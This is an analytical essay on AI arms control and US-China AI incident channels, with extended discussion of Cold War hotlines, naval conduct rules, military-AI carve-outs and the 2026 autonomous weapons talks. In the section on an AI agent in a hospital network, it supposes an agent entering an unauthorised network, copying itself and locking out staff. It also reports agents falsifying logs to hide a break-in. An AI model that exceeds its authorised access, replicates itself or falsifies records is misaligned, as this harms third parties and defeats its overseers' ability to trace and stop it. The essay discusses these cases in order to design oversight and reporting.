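| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets from the 1970s, early satellites: few obstacles to a deal | Aircraft, naval vessels: deals with limited inspection or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, later space technology: almost no deals |

A technology's position in this table can change. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union was putting missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known pads. The two governments then agreed limits on missiles without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the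 agreement, whereas Vaynman and Volpe credit the changes in the rockets and how they were based. Satellites improved and the rockets changed within a few years of each other, so we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed.

AI is not among the 24 technologies because Vaynman and Volpe included only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They quickly coded some of the technologies they left out, and rated both semiconductors and high-performance computers as widely used, with military uses that are hard to tell from civilian ones. They warn against reading much into the absence of treaties on such technologies, since states have had little reason to limit them.

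By the same criteria, an AI model belongs in the bottom right of the table. A satellite cannot photograph it. Developers can train military and civilian models with the same methods on the same chips, and a user may be able to use a general model for military planning just by giving it different instructions. The same model can write software for a bank and summarise intercepted messages for a spy agency, and copying it costs very little.

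*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the data centres that train frontier models between missile silos and biotechnology plants in how easy they are to monitor. Silos are easy to observe, while a fermenter in a biotechnology plant may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A large training cluster needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power, so outsiders can find it, but they can't tell from outside whether it is serving a commercial laboratory, an intelligence agency or both. Governments could perhaps make military and commercial uses easier to tell apart, as happened with rockets, by running military models only in separate, declared data centres. But they would lose the convenience of commercial computing, and their enemies would know which buildings to strike.

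### Ratification and leaders' beliefs

These models mostly treat a state as one person with one set of interests, but real negotiators also have to win approval for a deal at home. A US treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 senators can block terms that the president and every foreign government have accepted. Wolfsthal (2020) reported that some analysts saw no viable future for arms control deals that need the Senate's approval. A government negotiating with Washington may be reluctant to make its best offer if it expects the Senate to demand more.

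Such demands often concern verification. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate, not scientific findings. Opponents of the ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, but the opponents treated any chance of evasion as reason enough to reject the ban. The treaty that governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

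A legislature can also hurry negotiators. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, shortly before the US government's authority to negotiate expired. The deadline was believable because the administration had not asked Congress to extend it.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opposition is a serious obstacle only because the trade-off is severe, since each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other's hawks. This explanation fits the test ban well but the 1987 missile treaty less well. By their own account, Soviet leaders accepted inspections largely because they had decided that their generals were protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence rather than military strength. The inspection plan had also become narrower, but much of the change was in the leaders' beliefs. If the severity of the trade-off depends on who assesses it, the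 explanation should include politics and beliefs. Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network, it argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

Leaders may also want something other than mutual restraint. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of negotiation, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued several of them at once in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a leader who wants superiority should welcome a deal that preserves it at lower cost. But the rival must also sign, and it is unlikely to accept second place unless it expects to stay there anyway.

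### When neither side knows who is ahead

In a second version of Fearon's model, each state knows how much it would lose by going without a deal, but not how much the other would. The state that would lose less holds out longer to show that it is stronger. If both already knew which was stronger, neither would need to show it. AI rivals may each expect to be ahead, and secrecy about their progress could therefore delay an agreement even if it hid no cheating.

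Cheating would be harder to deter if it gave a lasting lead. In the repeated game, the victim can punish a cheat by withdrawing cooperation. But if one round of undetected cheating also gave the cheat 5 in every later round, no discount factor would sustain the deal, because 5 forever is always better than 3 forever. Fearon made a similar point about deals that shift future bargaining power, where the threat of retaliation is little deterrent if the victim will be too weak to carry it out.

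Daley applies this to a deal in which the United States and China declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. Both might want such warnings if they expected to keep developing AI and thought a small lead would not last. If they expected a lead to become permanent, the government that was behind would still want the warning, but the one in front would have no reason to give it. Daley assumes, but does not try to show, that the two could find acceptable terms.

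Even governments that wanted the warning could fail to agree. Fear of spying would lead each to restrict the data it shared. The gaps would leave doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents would use to demand closer checks, and those demands would increase the fear of spying. Better AI might not help, because tools that detect a hidden training run could also reveal a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records. Daley proposes monitoring that separates proof of compliance from other secrets, but calls it conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state. The checks would also have to be fast. If inspectors discovered a forbidden run only after the developer had finished and copied the model, it would be too late for the other government to stop the breach.

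## Can rivals share conduct and incident rules without founding an institution?

Rivals can share conduct and incident rules without founding an institution, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for much of the Cold War. Two governments can promise to warn each other of accidents, or to keep their warships from colliding, without admitting inspectors. Such promises are confidence-building measures, usually voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting their forces. The United States and China have fewer of these measures and have used them less, but in 2026 they began to add one for AI.

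### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China last held official talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called the gap of more than two years remarkable, given the growing number of incidents with frontier systems. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

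The United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match almost word for word. But the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in November 2026". The two militaries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

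"SI" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and kept writing "artificial intelligence". Neither government had to give way, so the name did not hold up the talks. It could still cause a dispute later, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A government embarrassed by an ordinary AI agent could claim that a rule on "SI incidents" does not cover it. The two sides could prevent this by giving both names the same definition.

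On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control (The Straits Times, *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan*, 2026). The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session for the exchange due in November.

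Bessent gave the most specific result in a television interview the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two conditions differ. A drone that picks its own target on patrol would break the first but perhaps not the second, since a single strike may not count as a major action. A commander might also be "involved" by approving an operation in the morning and seeing none of the machine's later choices. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

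Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump repeated his opposition to "globalist" AI regulation at the APEC meeting. Back in Washington, he said that the United States and China could work on safeguards together, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A bilateral channel suits this position better than an international body because no third country gets a vote.

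### What officials still have to decide

Leaders can announce a channel, but officials then have to know when to use it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' backing produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

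Experts disagree about which incidents should count. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's trigger would produce many more alerts, including some about trivial break-ins, but Chan's would make officials wait until they knew how bad the harm was. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, includes deliberate attacks that use AI as well as accidents. A government is unlikely to announce its own attack, though it might pass on a warning about criminals.

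Governments also depend on companies to tell them about incidents. Triolo points out that both governments would first need domestic rules that make major AI firms report serious ones. Existing rules set very different deadlines. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gave developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious network incident. Under such deadlines, if an American AI agent damaged a Chinese system, Beijing could know two weeks before any American official did and might take Washington's silence as a sign of guilt.

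An alert can also reveal secrets, such as what an unreleased model can do or which weakness it exploited. The sender chooses the wording, so an alert exposes much less than an inspection would. Still, VOA reports that Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

### Hotlines and duties to warn

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from Khrushchev to President Kennedy took almost twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The following June the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct teleprinter link. Each leader sent written messages in his own language, which gave the translators time to work and left both sides with a record. The memorandum required each government to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government, but did not oblige either to send any. When Israeli forces attacked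 an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, during the war of June 1967, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate.

The 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war added duties to warn. Each side must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The side that owns the weapon must try to make it harmless. Each side must also report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems if they could create such a risk, and give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory towards the other. A government does not have to know the cause of an incident or wait for damage before reporting it. Both features would suit AI, because a company may need weeks to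 work out why an agent did something.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, with staff on duty around the clock. The centres exchange routine notices in standard formats, such as those on missile launches, and leave crises to the leaders' hotline. The staff therefore practise every week on messages that cause no alarm. The link was still in use during the war in Ukraine. In November 2024 Russia used it to warn the United States about half an hour before firing a new intermediate-range missile at a Ukrainian city.

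The US and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres have worked less well for cyber incidents than for missile launches. The two countries agreed in 2013 to use the centres for questions about cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration sent a warning through them about interference in the American election. Russia continued to deny responsibility. American satellites can confirm that a missile took off when Russia said it would, but nothing comparable shows who directed a hacker. An AI channel would have the same difficulty unless companies kept records that could link an AI agent to its operator.

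### How Incidents at Sea works

American and Soviet warships used to follow each other closely, and each side's aircraft flew low over the other's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against two Soviet warships on consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which sets rules for how their captains and pilots behave when they meet.

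Ships must follow the international rules for preventing collisions and stay well clear of each other. A ship watching another must keep far enough away to avoid a collision and must not embarrass or endanger the other ship. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots must use caution near the other side's ships and may not perform aerobatics over them. Captains signal what they are about to do, and each government gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.

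The agreement sets no minimum distance in metres. Soviet negotiators wanted one, but the Americans resisted, partly because it would have hindered close surveillance. They also objected that a safe distance for two slow ships in clear weather may be dangerous when one of them is a carrier launching aircraft, that captains would argue over measurements, and that some would sail right up to the limit. The two governments left the question to a committee, which never agreed on a figure.

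The rules don't give a distance for "well clear", so the navies themselves decide afterwards what it meant. A captain's complaint goes through the naval attaché, the officer who represents his navy at the embassy. Once a year, delegations led by an admiral meet in one of the two capitals to review incidents using photographs and charts. The discussion is confidential, so an admiral can admit that one of his captains behaved badly without embarrassing his government. Both sides have complaints, which gives each a reason to take the other's seriously.

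American officials reported fewer serious incidents after the 1972 agreement. Relations were also improving, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the agreement caused. But the navies kept meeting after relations worsened again, which suggests both found the arrangement useful. The agreement did not settle what ships were entitled to do. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. The governments needed a separate statement on the law in 1989 to end that dispute.

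An AI version could copy the annual review more easily than the conduct rules. "Well clear" works because captains everywhere learn the same rules of navigation and share an idea of good seamanship. Engineers have no equally settled standards for AI agents. Ships also have flags and commanding officers, whereas the agent that causes an incident may be run by a private customer. An early AI rule would therefore probably need to be more specific than the naval one, for instance by listing systems that agents must never enter.

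### The weaker record between the United States and China

In 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It commits them to regular meetings on safety at sea but sets no rules for captains. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For hours the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls.

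The two navies, along with 19 others, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in Qingdao in 2014. It gives crews a common set of signals and advises them not to point weapons or fire-control radars at each other. The code is voluntary and does not cover coast guards, which are involved in many of the confrontations in the South China Sea. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* there, so the code evidently did not restrain the Chinese captain or his superiors.

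China has also cut off contact in protest. It suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two governments agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but have rarely used it since. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

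These refusals reflect an argument about what safety rules permit. China holds that a coastal state may restrict foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. If it agrees on how an American spy plane should fly near Hainan, it may appear to accept that the plane has a right to be there. Chinese officials have compared such rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. American officials reply that international law allows these operations, that they will continue with or without safety rules, and that a collision can kill Chinese crews too. They add that Chinese ships also gather intelligence in America's own zone, for example near Hawaii.

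The reply is convincing on safety but answers the complaint less well, because American forces operate off China far more often than Chinese forces operate off the United States. The Soviet navy sailed worldwide and shadowed American ships, so Moscow had more to gain from common rules than China does. China may come to value them more as its navy travels further.

A similar argument could arise over AI. The best-known intrusions so far involved agents from an American company, so Beijing might worry that a notification rule would let American firms break into Chinese systems and then apologise. Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne, so Washington has the same worry about intrusions by Chinese models. The rule could address both worries by stating that a warning does not excuse the intrusion or settle who must pay for it.

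Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, see more promise in this history. They propose a standing AI dialogue that draws on the 1998 agreement, and argue that the two countries can sustain such talks if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. This seems right for ordinary years, but talks would be harder to sustain in a crisis over Taiwan, which has led China to stop talking before. An AI channel run by civilian agencies might outlast one run by the two militaries, since Beijing's 2022 protest heavily disrupted military contacts, although China suspended some civilian talks too.

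### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company's AI agent is testing the security of a client's computers. It follows a wrong address and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, China, at 1 a.m. It copies itself onto a server and locks the staff out of the prescription records. Nobody in the US government knows about the test.

Suppose a Chinese hospital detects an intrusion from a rented server in Singapore, and its engineers cannot tell whether the intruder is a criminal, a spy or an AI system acting outside its operator's control. A text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that rivals could easily misread such an incident as intentional escalation. A useful rule would therefore let China ask about an intrusion before identifying its source, and would give the other side a deadline to answer, perhaps two hours.

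To answer in time, the company must be able to match the server and the time to one of its agents, using records that the agent cannot change. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Developers would have to keep a second set of records on a system their agents cannot reach.

Once the company finds the agent, it should stop the agent before investigating. It must also tell a US government office that is open at that hour. SB 53 might not help, because its definition of a loss-of-control incident requires death or bodily injury, and so far no patient has come to harm. The company's lawyers may want to wait, but a national rule could reduce that temptation by setting a short deadline and providing that an early report is not an admission of fault.

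American officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing. They could spend hours debating how much damage a locked prescription system does. It would be quicker to agree in advance that any unauthorised entry into a hospital, power grid, water system or nuclear facility must be reported, whatever the damage.

The first message can be short, but it should give the time of entry, the addresses the agent used, whether the company has stopped it, how to recognise copies, and a person to call. It can leave out the cause, which the company does not know yet, and the model's code, which the hospital does not need. On the Chinese side, a duty officer should be able to acknowledge the message and pass the technical details to the hospital without asking permission. The political reply can wait for the leadership. Separating the acknowledgement from the political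 reply would avoid some of what went wrong in 2001, when the Americans could not tell whether anyone was listening.

The copy on the hospital's server is still running. The company cannot reach it without breaking in again, so the rule should forbid the company from trying and have the hospital remove the copy using the details in the message. China also needs to judge whether the warning is honest, since a government could pass off a failed attack as an accident. The American account becomes more believable if the intrusion stops when Washington said it would and the hospital finds no sign of stolen files, though a careful spy could arrange both. One incident may never settle the question, but a yearly review like the two navies' could show whether the "accidents" keep reaching targets that an intelligence agency would want.

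The procedure would partly fail if the agent ran on a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer might have no record of the agent and no way to stop it. The two governments could then promise only to share what they learned.

A bilateral channel would also not help third parties, such as a hospital in Australia. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments negotiated a convention on nuclear accidents in about five months. It requires a state to notify other countries that an accident may affect, directly or through the IAEA. An AI body could pass on warnings in the same way without inspecting anyone, if Washington and Beijing were willing to send them.

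## Should the body's mandate cover military AI?

The hospital in Chengdu would be less likely to get its warning if an army had been running the agent. No defence ministry wants to tell a rival what its software was doing abroad, so negotiators on both sides would probably ask for a carve-out, a clause that removes a subject from a body's mandate. Governments drafting an AI charter can exclude military AI entirely or borrow one of three other clauses from nuclear, space and chemical agreements.

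### Four clauses from existing agreements

The General Assembly limited the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue to non-military AI. Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention likewise says that "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" of the convention. A party also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still respect international law and the party's democratic institutions. So, unlike an army, an intelligence agency that uses AI to sift messages has some duties under the convention.

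Governments accepted duties for their courts, police forces and welfare offices in return for leaving out their armies. The drafters had a precedent in the Council of Europe's 1949 Statute, which excludes national defence. But a general-purpose model can have both civilian and military uses. The US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. Companies use Anthropic's models for office work. A panel on non-military AI can study how often such a model makes mistakes, but it is not supposed to examine the consequences of those mistakes in a list of targets. A government could also put a project outside the mandate by transferring it to the defence ministry.

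The IAEA's model safeguards agreement from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153, contains a narrower exemption. The NPT bars members without nuclear weapons from making them, but not from putting reactors in submarines. Italy and the Netherlands wanted to keep that option during the treaty negotiations. Inspectors cannot easily visit a submarine on patrol, so paragraph 14 lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty permits.

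The state must tell the agency about the activity and confirm that it will not use the material for explosives or break an earlier promise to use it only peacefully. The two then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state reports the total quantity and composition of the exempted material to the agency and keeps those figures current, and safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency's consent covers only timing, procedure and reporting, so the agency has no say in the military activity and receives no classified information about it.

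Under this bargain the navy keeps its secrets and the agency knows how much uranium has left its supervision. But for years a state may hold enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs where no inspector can see it. By 2025 no state had completed such an arrangement, so there is little experience of how well it works. Brazil, which is developing a submarine reactor, and Australia, which plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines under a pact with the United States and Britain, had both opened talks with the agency. China objects to the Australian plan and wants all IAEA members to discuss the terms, which Australia regards as a matter for itself and the agency.

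The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states all wanted the International Space Station to be used for peaceful purposes, but they did not agree on what "peaceful" meant. The United States has long read it as "non-aggressive", which leaves room for military research. Others read it as "non-military". Article 9 of their 1998 agreement leaves the question to the partner that provides each module, which is to "determine whether a contemplated use of that element is for peaceful purposes". NASA could therefore allow a Pentagon experiment in an American laboratory, but it would need European approval to run it in Europe's Columbus laboratory. No partner may use this right to cut another off from shared resources such as electricity.

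The drawback of this self-judging clause is that nobody can overrule a partner's judgement, however implausible. The station has nevertheless kept operating since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That July, NASA and the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, agreed to carry each other's crew. The same month, Roscosmos published photographs of three cosmonauts on board with the flags of two Russian-backed separatist regions of Ukraine. NASA condemned the display, but the joint flights went ahead, and Russia later committed itself to the station until 2028.

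The clause only partly explains this. The Russian segment provides much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit and the American segment provides most of the electricity, so neither side could easily run the station alone. The station also has little military value, so the partners have had few judgements to dispute.

The Chemical Weapons Convention could not ban every toxic chemical or let each state decide which purposes were acceptable. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water, but armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. The convention therefore defines chemical weapons to include toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement and military uses that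 do not depend on toxicity. A waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine, but a bomb filled with it is a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is not on the convention's lists of controlled chemicals.

This rule lets industry keep its materials and also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, but it leads to continuing arguments about which purposes are allowed. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. It was unclear whether the convention's exception for law enforcement covered this. The convention's members did not settle the question until 2021, when they voted, over Russia's objections, that the exception does not cover spraying such chemicals as aerosols.

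An AI charter could ban a purpose in the same way, for instance any use of AI to launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. But this may be harder to verify than a ban on chemical weapons, because the same model file may be able to plan both deliveries and a bombing raid. Chemical inspectors can often infer a purpose from types and quantities, such as when a ministry has 500 tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient and no factory that needs it.

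### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments have tried for more than a decade to write rules for one military use of AI, lethal autonomous weapons. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument on these weapons "without prejudging its nature". This wording let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same text as governments that opposed one, because neither side had to concede what the text would become.

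The group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years, and by March 2026 delegates were worried about the last meeting. In a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Pakistan's representative recalled that at the end of the 2023 talks, at one or two in the morning, delegations were asking each other whether they could live with each passage, and they deleted almost everything. Belgium suggested a report that would preserve the group's work without requiring every delegation to endorse every word.

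The last day of talks, in September 2026, went only somewhat better. US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors, each side with about ten legal experts, according to IANS. They removed requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. The final text also no longer referred to ethics, the design and development of the weapons, or tracing how a system reached a decision. States that wanted a stricter text had to choose between a weaker report and none, because the group had no sessions left.

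They accepted the weaker report, and the group adopted it by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) criticises the cuts but credits the report with keeping a definition, an affirmation that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

In the transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate argued against going further. The delegate said that existing law already applies in full, that each state should choose its own form of human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. The last claim might be right, since frightened and tired soldiers also make terrible mistakes. But it depends on the weapons working predictably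 and reliably, and the Russian and American delegations had just removed that requirement. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that another mandate merely to deliberate would resolve nothing.

### What the September report left ambiguous

Paragraph 25 of the report defines these systems as weapons and technological components "operating together". Together they must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross called the definition in the July draft the foundation for all the later provisions and urged states not to narrow it (ICRC, 2026). The September wording may have widened it.

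Earlier drafts, such as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the components to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari explains how this differs from "operating together". A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station is not functionally integrated with the weapon. It might still be "operating together" with it. The chair said that the two phrases mean the same thing and that he avoided "functionally integrated" only because delegations understood it differently. Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may check it and a third unit may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so nobody could say in advance what belongs to the weapon system.

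This would matter for an AI charter that borrowed the definition. A general-purpose model that analysed the sensor data might count as a component of a weapon, even if its developer also sold it to banks. Governments might then have to review its legality before using it in war, as the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. It isn't clear that the negotiators intended this.

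Shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair also put two readings of paragraph 25 on record, according to a United Nations transcript. Under one, the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for. The group had declined proposals to define it by purpose. This is the opposite of the chemical rule. A government can't escape the definition by calling an autonomous weapon defensive, but the definition also covers systems that their owners never intend to use without a human operator.

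His other reading concerns the phrase "specific group of targets". If officers send a weapon against one particular armoured column, they have determined the group themselves, and the weapon seems to fall outside the definition. If they set it to destroy tanks and it selects which objects to attack, the definition covers it. Cases in between are open to dispute, such as when officers draw a box on a map and set the weapon to attack every vehicle inside.

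Türkiye gave a third set of readings in an interpretative statement, which lets a state join a decision while recording how it understands it. Türkiye reads "must" throughout the report as restating existing duties, which bind each state only as far as its own treaties do, and Türkiye has not joined the First Additional Protocol. It also said that human control does not have to be constant, that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, and that the text should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Türkiye did not block the report, but the other delegations can't cite it as proof that Türkiye accepts any new duty.

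### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, which no other state backed. The United States proposed taking five years to write non-binding guidelines, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating a set of rules.

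In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favor of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, or about 55% of its members. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for an instrument, as the Red Cross noted in a statement to the conference quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That support would have been enough in the Assembly, but the convention requires consensus.

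Reports conflict on whether France and Germany wanted binding rules. RBC-Ukraine, relaying the Guardian, lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, while International Business Times UK, relaying NPR, says they called for a strict timetable towards binding rules. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that they had joined 40 other states in declaring an earlier draft ready for negotiation. That fits NPR's account better, although a government can think a draft ready for negotiation and still prefer a non-binding result. RBC-Ukraine also reports diplomats as saying that, of the two main opponents of a treaty, Russia was deliberately dragging out the talks, while the United States was looking for a statement that everyone could accept.

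On 21 November the conference agreed to have the expert group "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The group may also recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen positively or negatively, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The group's previous task was to list elements of an instrument, so asking it for the instrument itself is some progress. But the governments that oppose a treaty have given up nothing, because they can still refuse a binding form in 2028. They would lose that ability only if supporters took the text to a forum that decides by vote.

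### The UN exchange and the REAIM summits

Autonomous weapons are a small part of military AI, which also includes software that suggests targets, sorts intelligence or recommends a course of action to a commander. In December 2025 the General Assembly called for an informal exchange on military AI as a whole, which the UN held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants feared faster decisions in battle would leave less time for human judgement and make escalation more likely. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information. Russia rejected anything binding, and the participants agreed on little beyond continuing the talks.

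The United States had voted against the resolution and stayed away, saying that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate sovereignty. Russia had also voted against it but attended and submitted a paper. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, Russia was willing to have a dialogue if it worked by consensus and included all the major powers. Russia suggested the UN Disarmament Commission as the forum, although American objections had kept that body from meeting formally in 2026. Most states present wanted a new UN working group open to everyone. China also supported a new process, but because it is a military power with advanced AI, it may become more cautious once a text would limit its forces.

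The Netherlands had meanwhile started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring governments together with companies and researchers. The summits produce non-binding documents. The United States and China both endorsed the first document, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the next in Seoul in 2024, but China declined. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries endorsed the *Pathways to Action*, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The United States and China did not endorse it.

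The A Coruña document was meant to put the earlier summits' ideas into practice, so governments may have dropped out as the text became more specific. But the American administration had also changed since Seoul. Washington had suspended work on its own political declaration on military AI, which was no more binding than the summits' documents, so the text's details cannot fully explain the withdrawals. Russia has been excluded from the summits because of its invasion of Ukraine, and calls them an attempt by a narrow group to impose ready-made solutions. Kenya plans to host the next summit in April 2027.

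### May one owner of a shared model use it for its army?

The question of military use is more pressing when rival states own the technology together, because one of them may want its armed forces to use a frontier model that they all trained. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Other proposals are modeled on CERN or on Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites.

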